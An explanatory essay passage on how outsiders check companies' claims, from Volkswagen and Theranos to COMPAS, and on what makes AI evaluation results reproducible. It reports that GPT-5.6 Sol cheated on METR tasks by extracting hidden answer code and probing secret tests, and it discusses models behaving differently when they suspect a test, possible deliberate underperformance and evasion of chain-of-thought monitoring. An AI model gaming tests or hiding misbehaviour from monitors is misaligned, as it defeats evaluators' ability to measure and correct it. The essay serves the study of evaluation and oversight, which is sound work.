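California's regulators, working with the EPA, retested the cars themselves and asked increasingly specific questions. According to the EPA's notice of violation, Volkswagen confessed only after the agencies made clear that they wouldn't certify its 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. The California Air Resources Board (2015) dates the admission to 3 September 2015. Volkswagen's general counsel acknowledged in court that employees were still deleting files after the admission (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

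The scheme covered about 590,000 American cars, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a further $15.7 billion in earlier settlements. Carder and colleagues note that the EPA had also sued Volkswagen over defeat devices in 1974 and settled for $120,000. After the later scheme, Volkswagen had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of equipment that had revealed the cheating. California added screening tests to the standard ones and soon applied them to Volkswagen's larger engines, which also had a defeat device. Carder and colleagues suggested going further by using "surprise" driving sequences or changing the sequence from time to time.

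For under $70,000, outsiders showed that official test results didn't indicate how much two car models emitted on the road, but they couldn't show why. Establishing the cause took regulators who could stop the company from selling cars.

### Theranos's blood tests

Theranos, a California start-up, claimed to run a wide range of blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. It began selling tests in Walgreens pharmacies in 2013, and investors came to value it at about $9 billion. The company published almost nothing that would let other scientists judge its machine, the Edison. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for his work on unreliable research, criticized this as "stealth research" in *JAMA* in early 2015.

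By then some employees already knew there was a problem. Erika Cheung joined the company as a laboratory associate in October 2013, soon after university. *Startup Ethics*, a paper on how scientists and engineers at Theranos behaved, reports that she checked an Edison with a sample of known concentration before running a patient's vitamin D test. A result more than two standard deviations from the known value counted as a failure, and the machine failed twice. A colleague from the research department then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's blood and sent out the result. Cheung later testified that this happened frequently and that nobody had defined an outlier.

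A working machine fails a check like that about 5% of the time, so two failures in a row should happen roughly once in 400 attempts. But if staff can delete data points until the machine passes, a broken machine passes about as often as a working one, so a pass is no evidence that the machine works.

Her colleague Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather George Shultz sat on the board, found a different weakness. American laboratories must periodically analyse samples from an outside body, and they must treat these samples as they treat patients' blood. In *Bad Blood* (2018), the journalist John Carreyrou recounts that Theranos analysed them on commercial machines, although it used Edisons for some of its patients' tests, so the check covered only other companies' equipment. Shultz wrote to New York State's regulators under a false name, and an official told him that the practice sounded like cheating.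 He raised his concerns with the chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, got a scornful reply from her deputy, and resigned.

Both of them became sources for Carreyrou, who published *Hot Startup Theranos Has Struggled With Its Blood-Test Technology* in the Wall Street Journal in October 2015. A former senior employee told him that at the end of 2014 Theranos was routinely using the Edison for only 15 of the more than 200 tests it offered. Carreyrou also had his own blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory, much as reporters now test chatbots themselves. Theranos called the article "factually and scientifically erroneous" and blamed disgruntled former employees and competitors. Its lawyers had been pursuing Shultz for months, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal defence.

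Cheung had meanwhile written to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories. Its inspectors arrived in September 2015, and in January 2016 the agency told Theranos that failings in its laboratory put patients in "immediate jeopardy". The inspectors had access to quality records that nobody else outside the company could have obtained. These showed that 29% of the quality checks on Theranos's own machines in October 2014 were out of range. After the inspection, Theranos voided two years of Edison results. The agency revoked the laboratory's certificate, the company closed in 2018, and in 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

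Outside researchers also tested Theranos. *Evaluation of Direct-to-Consumer Low-Volume Lab Tests in Healthy Adults* (Kidd et al., 2016) compared 22 common blood measurements from Theranos with those from its two big conventional competitors, Quest and LabCorp, using blood from 60 healthy volunteers in Phoenix, Arizona. Theranos flagged results as abnormal 1.6 times as often as the others did, and its cholesterol results weren't equivalent to theirs. Theranos disputed the study's methods.

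This is decent evidence of a problem, but much weaker than what the employees had. The volunteers' true values were unknown, so the researchers could only compare the companies with one another, and 15 of the 22 measurements varied significantly between services. Customers also couldn't tell which machine had analysed their blood. Someone who had read only this study might have concluded that Theranos was a somewhat less reliable laboratory, but wouldn't have guessed that its own machine did so few of the tests or that staff were deleting failed checks.

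### COMPAS and the dispute over fairness

American courts have used a score called COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret and claimed that the score predicted reoffending about equally well for black and white defendants.

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested the score without the formula. It used Florida's public records law to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then matched them with court and jail records for the following two years. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues reported that the score was biased against black defendants. They also published their data and code.

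These are ProPublica's counts. "Flagged" means the defendant got a medium or high score, and "reoffended" means police records showed a new offence within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |

ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, the score had flagged 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%). Black defendants in this group were almost twice as likely to have been flagged.

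Northpointe replied that courts use the score in the other direction, to estimate how likely a flagged defendant is to reoffend. Among flagged black defendants, 1,369 out of 2,174 (63%) reoffended, compared with 505 out of 854 (59%) among flagged white defendants. By this standard, usually called calibration or predictive parity, a flag meant nearly the same thing for both groups.

Both calculations are correct, and they come from the same eight numbers. The cause of the conflict is that 51% of the black defendants reoffended, by this measure, and 39% of the white ones. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who worked with ProPublica's data in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), set out how the quantities depend on each other:

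$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

The false positive rate (FPR), ProPublica's measure, is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged. Northpointe's measure, *v*, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The share of the group that reoffends is *p*, and the share of reoffenders that the score misses is *m*.

Even if Northpointe had made *v* and *m* identical for both groups, the false positive rates would have differed, because *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.06 for the black defendants and 0.65 for the white ones. COMPAS would have flagged black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not. The real gap was wider, largely because COMPAS also missed 48% of white reoffenders and only 28% of black ones. In 2016, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result, that no risk score can satisfy both kinds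 of fairness unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

The newsroom's percentages and the company's were compatible, so checking the arithmetic could not settle the argument. The dispute was over which error matters more, a moral question that can't be resolved with data. Because the records were published, outsiders were able to establish this within months. Without the records, the public would have had two sets of percentages and no way to see that both could be correct.

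Outside researchers also used the open data to find weaknesses in both COMPAS and ProPublica's analysis. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found a mistake in ProPublica's work. It had applied a two-year cutoff to everyone except people who reoffended, so its data included over 40% too many reoffenders. The correct reoffending rate was 36%, not the 45% in ProPublica's data. Correcting the mistake changes the share of flagged people who reoffended, but Barenstein found that it had little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still held.

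The practical effect was modest. In July 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS but ordered that they receive written warnings about its limits, including questions about how it classifies minority offenders.

### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is male or female. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ sold such software online, and none of them published its accuracy for different skin types. The researchers collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by gender and skin type, and ran them through all three products. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

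Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published it as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They used the same photographs and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, that the original audit hadn't covered. These are the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | In the first audit? | 2017 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
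| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies that the researchers had publicly named improved a lot within about 15 months. The two they hadn't named, Amazon and Kairos, were about as bad in 2018 as the others had been in 2017. This is some of the best available evidence that a published audit changes what companies do. But nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too, from a worse starting point. And with only five companies, one or two unusual ones could produce the whole pattern.

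The companies may also have improved their systems' results on the audit photographs more than their accuracy on faces in general. Both rounds used the same photographs, and by 2018 the companies knew what kind of faces the auditors used. IBM's case shows why companies' own figures should be checked. When the first audit came out, IBM announced an improved version and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, using similar photographs it had collected itself. Raji and Buolamwini later measured 17.0%. The difference in photographs may explain part of this fivefold gap, but probably not all of it.

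Amazon objected that the follow-up had used an outdated version of its software, and that guessing gender is a different task from identifying people, which is what the police use face recognition for. The second objection is right up to a point, because the audit tested one function and a reader can't infer from it how often the police would arrest the wrong person. In June 2020 IBM left the general face-recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its product. The immediate reason was the protests after the killing of George Floyd, so the audits were only part of the cause.

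### Who usually catches the company

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often each kind of checker succeeds, because people remember the dramatic ones. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales identified who had brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004.

Excluding the fraud cases that the companies' own leadership revealed, no single group revealed as many as a fifth. Employees revealed about 17%, the media and industry regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose job is to police this kind of fraud, about 7%.

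Auditors see far more of a company's books than journalists do, so access alone can't explain who exposes fraud. Dyck and colleagues attribute much of the difference to incentives. Companies choose and pay their auditors, and an experiment with factory auditors in India found that this arrangement affects what auditors report. Money also mattered for employees. An American law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered. It covers much of healthcare, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

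In 2006, some Volkswagen engineers objected to the company's emissions defeat device and took their concerns to the head of engine development. According to the statement of facts, he told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. People inside the company had known about the device for about eight years when university researchers testing rented cars noticed the high emissions. Employees who know about wrongdoing evidently also need someone to tell and a reason to take the risk.

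These percentages cover only detected frauds. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, a later paper by the same three economists, estimates that about two-thirds of corporate frauds go undetected. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after which its former clients came under unusually close scrutiny. If the estimate is right, no checker has a good record, and their ranking might change if undetected frauds were included.

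It's even harder to measure the misconduct that checkers prevent, since a company that behaves well out of fear of exposure leaves no violations to count. *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2022), by Jonas Heese, Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos and Caspar David Peter, compared the local sites of listed companies before and after a nearby newspaper closed. After a closure, recorded violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15%. The much larger rise in penalties suggests that the offences became more serious.

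The study tested whether a declining local economy could explain both the closures and the violations, and concluded that it couldn't. Its estimate may be too low, because violations enter the records only if an agency finds them, and agencies probably find fewer when no reporter is around to tip them off. But a factory that skips safety rules is very different from an AI laboratory, where national reporters compete for stories. The study is therefore better evidence that scrutiny deters companies in general than of how much it deters AI laboratories.

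### How far the comparison with AI goes

The engineers in West Virginia had two advantages that evaluators of frontier models often lack. The law set a limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre, which neither Volkswagen nor the engineers could change. The engineers could also get the cars from a rental agency.

AI laboratories mostly write their own thresholds, often in words rather than numbers, and can revise them. To show that a model has crossed one, an evaluator has to defend an interpretation of the threshold as well as the measurement. This problem arose in the dispute over whether Anthropic had doubled its pace of development. In that respect AI is closer to the COMPAS case, where everyone agreed on the counts but argued about what they meant. Claims that come with a number and a method, such as a rate of attacks on a decoy, are easier to check the way Thompson and colleagues checked the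 Jetta.

In each of the older cases, outsiders gained access to the product or its results without the company's permission. Volunteers could visit a pharmacy, Buolamwini and Gebru could use the software online, and Florida law made the COMPAS scores available. Outsiders cannot buy an unreleased AI model, so they depend on an invitation from the laboratory or on an employee. Theranos is therefore a better precedent for unreleased models than Volkswagen.

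Released models are easier to test, in some ways easier than cars. Anyone with an account can run thousands of tests, while the engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars had to rent them and drive the Passat to Seattle and back. But Volkswagen couldn't watch those drives. A laboratory can usually see what its customers ask its models, so it could in principle recognise an evaluator's account and treat it differently. These cases contain no evidence that any laboratory has done so, but Volkswagen's cheating is a reason not to assume that none would.

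The defeat device has a parallel in models that behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, but a model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone at the laboratory intending it. This makes the problem less scandalous but harder to fix, and it leaves no engineer's email ordering the behaviour for investigators to subpoena. The remedy in the Volkswagen case was to measure cars on the road. The equivalent for a model is to examine its ordinary use by customers and staff, but only the laboratory holds most of those records. Even with the records, this method works only for events that happen often. ProPublica could follow more than 7,000 people for two years, and around 45% of them reoffended in its data. For a rare catastrophe, comparable data would not exist until it was too late to be useful.

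Power over sales is also missing for AI models, or at least unreliable. Volkswagen disputed the evidence for more than a year and conceded when it risked losing the certificates it needed to sell cars. Theranos's laboratory also needed a certificate, and lost it. Governments have intervened against AI models, as the US Commerce Department did with Claude Fable 5, but an AI laboratory doesn't generally have to pass a regulator's test before selling a model. Pressure on their reputations did work on Microsoft and Face++, which could fix their software in months and had customers who cared. It would probably work less well where the fix is expensive or the laboratory doesn't know how to make one.

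Finally, AI models are harder to retest than cars. Volkswagen did alter its vehicles through updates, but an engineer could still go back to a particular Jetta and measure it again. An AI laboratory can change a model, its filters or its instructions overnight and keep the name. Any AI company that dislikes an audit can therefore complain, as Amazon did, that it tested an outdated version, and sometimes the complaint will be justified. Nobody can check unless the evaluator recorded exactly which version they tested and can still access it.

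## What makes an evaluation result reproducible

Volkswagen's official emissions results were reproducible, but the claim that the cars were clean was false. The West Virginia engineers also got clean readings when they ran the standard test on rollers. Repeating a test can show that the tester reported the result accurately, but an outsider usually has to change something about the test to find out whether the claim based on that result is true.

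### Rerunning, replicating and varying a test

An evaluation result is reproducible if others can obtain it again by following the published method. Suppose a laboratory gives its model 200 dangerous requests and reports that the model refused 98% of them. If an outsider sends the same requests to the same model with the same settings and also gets about 98%, the outsider has reproduced the result. If not, the laboratory left something out of its report, somebody made a mistake, or the model has changed since.

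A replication tests the same claim with fresh material, in this case 200 new requests on the same subjects. If the model refuses far fewer of them, the 98% probably reflected the original requests more than the model. The laboratory may have trained the model on those requests, for example, or picked easy ones.

The outsider could also check robustness, meaning whether the result holds under a reasonable change of method. They might translate the requests, spread each one over several messages, or have a person instead of another AI model decide what counts as a refusal. If the model refuses 98% of new requests in English but only 70% in Swahili, the laboratory's claim holds for English but not in general.

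Rerunning an evaluation gives the weakest evidence about safety because it repeats every flaw in the original test. It is still worth doing first because, unless someone can reproduce the original result, nobody can tell whether a different result from a new test comes from the new tasks or from a setting that the laboratory didn't mention.

### What an outsider needs to know

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists much of what evaluators should report. With a few additions, an outsider needs the following:

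| Detail | Why the result is hard to check without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | One name can cover several versions with different abilities |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal can look like an inability |
| Harness (the software around the model) | Memory and tools can decide whether a model finishes a long task at all |
| Prompts | The wording of instructions affects scores, and also how often a model cheats |
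| Token budget (how much text the model may read and write) | A model may fail only because it ran out |
| Number of attempts | A model that succeeds 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries 65% of the time |
| Scoring rule | Graders have to decide what to do with refusals, cheating and half-right answers |
| Tasks, and how the tester chose them | Some tasks may be faulty, leaked or unusually easy |
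| Raw outputs | Others can't rescore answers that they haven't seen |
| Uncertainty | A small difference may be chance |

The token budget alone can change a conclusion. In one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget AISI tried. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as what the model did with that budget, not as the most it can do. It also recommends giving the expected cost of one success where possible. Even at a 2% success rate, an attacker who can pay for fifty attempts will succeed once on average.

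### When two percentages disagree

Suppose the outsider tests the model from the example above and finds that it refuses 94% of the dangerous requests, where the laboratory reported 98%. This gap of four percentage points means that the model answered 6% of the requests instead of 2%, which is three times as many.

Chance could also produce a gap like this. The usual way to judge is to compare the gap with its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone tends to produce. For two percentages $p_1$ and $p_2$ from $n_1$ and $n_2$ prompts, it is:

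$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

If two testers use 200 prompts each, the standard error of the gap between their results is 1.9 percentage points. The gap is then about two standard errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about one time in 20. With 50 prompts each, the standard error is 3.9 points and the gap is about one standard error. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three, so the testers couldn't tell whether their results really differ. Each would need roughly 370 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

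The formula is rough when failures are rare. With 200 prompts each, the comparison is between 4 failures and 12, and the probability of a split this uneven, calculated exactly, is about 7%.

Raw outputs can make the comparison much more informative because they show which prompts the model answered. Suppose both testers used the same 200 prompts, and the model answered the same four both times and another eight only for the outsider. If nothing had changed between the tests, each of those eight disagreements would have been equally likely to go either way, so the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.8%. This is much stronger evidence of a real difference than the two percentages alone, which are the same as before.

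A result of zero failures needs its own treatment because the formula gives a standard error of zero. The 3/*n* rule of thumb, known as the rule of three, comes from finding the failure rate *p* at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A model that shows no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of about 1%. If it gets a million similar requests a day, that would be about 10,000 daily failures.

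This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are ten tasks run 30 times each, the absence of failures is strong evidence about those ten tasks but much weaker evidence about others. Even if about a quarter of all similar tasks triggered the failure, a sample of ten would include none of them 5% of the time.

### OpenAI's o3 and Meta's Llama 4

Two disputes in April 2025 made evaluators pay more attention to model versions. One involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its model o3 and claimed a score just over 25%, when other companies' models scored under 2% (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and on 18 April Epoch published the result of its own test, a score of about 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

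Chance doesn't explain the gap, which is about four standard errors if OpenAI's 180 problems and Epoch's 290 were equally difficult. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or that the different problem sets might be responsible. BusinessGhana notes that OpenAI's December figures included a lower score, which matched Epoch's. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and everyday usefulness, so it could perform differently from the demonstration version.

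Both numbers may well have been correct. The version, the harness, the computing power and the problems may all have changed between the two tests, and nobody outside OpenAI could work out how much each one mattered, because OpenAI never released the December version to the public. The o3 that people paid for was different from the version reported to score 25%.

It also emerged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and had access to most of the solutions. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI conceded that it should have told contributors more, and announced a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. Epoch's documentation is now unusually thorough. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the full prompt, the code, the software library versions and the limit of one million tokens per problem, and discloses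 OpenAI's funding.

Meta's case was less ambiguous. LMArena is a website where people type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised that the Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on LMArena, putting it in second place. Meta disclosed in the small print that it had used an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

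LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version of Maverick to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes and answers, tightened its rules for companies, and added the downloadable version to the ranking, where it placed around 32nd.

Shivalika Singh and colleagues then reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the release. LMArena disputed parts of the paper. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result, even if nobody customises any of them. Among 27 equally good variants, the luckiest will score about two standard errors above its true level. A rerun on fresh votes would remove that advantage, but readers can't detect it from a single published score.

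### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 the harness caused a bigger argument over ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, tests every company's models with the same "Standard" harness, in which a model's memory holds only its past moves and the notes it saves.

In July OpenAI objected to this method in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with "compaction", which summarises older material. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

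When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that OpenAI designed for the model. These are some of the results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
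| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra with memory and no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels, which is probably the right solution. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because differences in scores can't come from the harness. The Provider Adapter is closer to what customers get. For safety claims about what a model can't do, the higher score matters more. If the task had been breaking into a network, a tester who used only the Standard harness would have badly underestimated what an attacker could achieve by changing two settings. OpenAI accepts this implication in its playbook and asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding harness.

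With the Provider Adapter, ARC Prize can rerun the test but can't fully examine how Astra won, because it can't see the reasoning that the harness carries over between moves.

Much of the press compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol in a few months.

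### How METR scored a model that cheats

The scoring rule can matter even more than the harness. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests would check.

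METR (2026) normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of these a robust measurement.

Each rule for scoring cheating has a flaw. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it never did. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on, because Sol cheated on those tasks.

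METR still concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI shared. That seems reasonable, but it means the conclusion didn't really come from METR's own measurement. An earlier model, GPT-5.4, had the same problem. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate for it fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people read through the successes and removed the cheating.

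An outsider who prefers a different scoring rule needs the transcripts to apply it. If a laboratory publishes only one number, readers see the result only under the rule the laboratory chose.

### Faulty questions

A result can be reproducible and still be wrong if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified was long the standard measure of how well models write software. Each of its 500 tasks has a real bug report and hidden tests that a correct fix should pass. Three engineers checked each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

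For *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the bug report never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but called the function something else would fail.

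The faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the full set. If no model could solve them without having seen the answers, the highest possible score without that advantage would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, probably because it had seen the answers in training. OpenAI used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of the original solutions or problem statements. Gemini did this for one task from only its identification number.

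OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents with human supervision judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

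FrontierMath also had faults. An AI-assisted review led Epoch to correct 135 of its 350 problems and remove another 12 in June 2026, 42% of the set in total. Scores rose afterwards and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a summary by a marketing agency. We would expect this if errors in the answer key had lowered every model's score. A test with a bad answer key may therefore still be useful for comparing models, but it's a poor basis for claiming that a model falls short of some absolute level of ability.

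The faults these audits find can bias results in either direction. Overly strict tests make models look weaker than they are, while leaked answers and careless tests make them look stronger. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing faults in tests on which its own models did well, though by then the scores were so high that the tests had little promotional value left.

### The STREAM reporting standard

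Readers can spot some of these problems if they know what a report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a checklist for the system cards of frontier models. It covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge and has 28 criteria, including the number of questions and the qualifications of the human graders. A report gets one point for meeting a criterion, half a point for partly meeting it and none otherwise. The information has to be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search other documents.

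Under one of the more demanding criteria, a company should state which results would show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before the test. In the standard's invented example, a company commits in advance to treating a score under 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, as strong evidence that the model can't solve laboratory problems like an expert. Without this commitment, a company could see a score of 70% and then decide that it isn't worrying.

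STREAM rates only how well a company describes its tests. McCaslin and colleagues stress that a report could satisfy STREAM and still describe a terrible test, as long as readers could tell it was terrible.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the people behind the standard, then applied it to reports from spring 2025. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), covers OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It counts 23 criteria, apparently because some of the standard's 28 are alternatives to each other. For 16 of the 23, at least one report met the criterion at least partly for some test, and 8 of those 16 were met fully. None of the reports met the remaining 7. No company gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion.

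The companies also left out different information. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a test of practical virology knowledge but no scores for human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts but no confidence intervals. For its best-described test, Google DeepMind met only 5 of the 19 criteria that applied, compared with 11 of 20 for OpenAI and 11 of 23 for Anthropic.

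The format of a test can hide a difference between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, so o3 seemed no more dangerous in this respect. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers used their own format, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. They published that format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. The original result may have been reproducible, but it wasn't robust to a change of format, possibly because both models had reached the ceiling of the easier version.

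These findings have some limits. Reed and colleagues judged companies against a standard they had helped write, which the companies hadn't seen when they published their reports. The researchers did send their assessments to the companies for comment. They also chose reports that were among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

### Obstacles to checking a result

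Publishing the tasks lets outsiders rerun a test, but the tasks can then end up in the next model's training data. The simplest solution is to keep them secret, as Epoch does with all but 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems. Outsiders then can't repeat the full test, however well Epoch documents its method, and have little chance of noticing mistakes. But SWE-bench Verified was public, and its faults still took about a year and a half to come out.

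A compromise is to share some problems with a laboratory, hold back others and compare the scores. Epoch AI did this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath's hardest tier. *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the model solved 10 of the held-out problems (50%) and 5 of the shared ones (18%), and that Epoch found no evidence of overfitting, which is learning the particular problems instead of the general skill. That is reassuring, but such a higher score on the held-out problems suggests that they were easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the shared ones. A fairer check would be whether OpenAI's models do better on the shared problems, relative to the held-out ones, than its competitors' models do.

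Some test content is too dangerous to publish. STREAM proposes publishing an example question with the sensitive words blacked out, describing how difficult and typical it is, and showing the full version to an outside body such as AISI, which then confirms publicly that the test was sound. Readers still have to trust that the outside body is independent.

Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a test because the company has retired the model or, as with the December version of o3, never released it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised that for as long as it exists it will keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released. That makes later tests possible in principle, though it doesn't give outsiders access. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model, such as Llama 4 Maverick, can test it indefinitely. For other models, the best protection is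 to save every transcript. People can then rescore the old answers after the model is gone, although they can't test it on new questions.

The hardest obstacle is that models may notice they are being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it learn that high scores might lead the company to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. The model still answered correctly. But OpenAI's playbook reports that in 52% of these samples, the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend), compared with none in the control condition. The model may have answered correctly because it is honest or because it recognised the test.

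Testers can partly address the problem of models suspecting that they are being tested. They can make tests more realistic, replay real work, and compare how a model behaves when it voices this suspicion and when it doesn't. These methods help, but a model can be suspicious without writing it down. The comparison is also flawed because models are more likely to become suspicious in strange situations, which may affect their behaviour in other ways.

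Reading a model's chain of thought works as a check only as long as the reasoning is candid. METR was therefore pleased that OpenAI didn't train Sol against its chain of thought, since punishing a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to stop writing them down. METR even took some comfort from Sol's open cheating and its attempts to conceal misbehaviour, because if OpenAI could catch these, it would probably have caught something worse. METR warned that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

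About ten weeks later, OpenAI reported such a drop for Astra. Astra may behave better than Sol, or it may have recognised the tests. Rerunning the same tests can't show which, because a model that recognised them once would presumably recognise them again. According to METR, finding out whether models are just getting better at evading monitoring requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

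## What makes an evaluator independent

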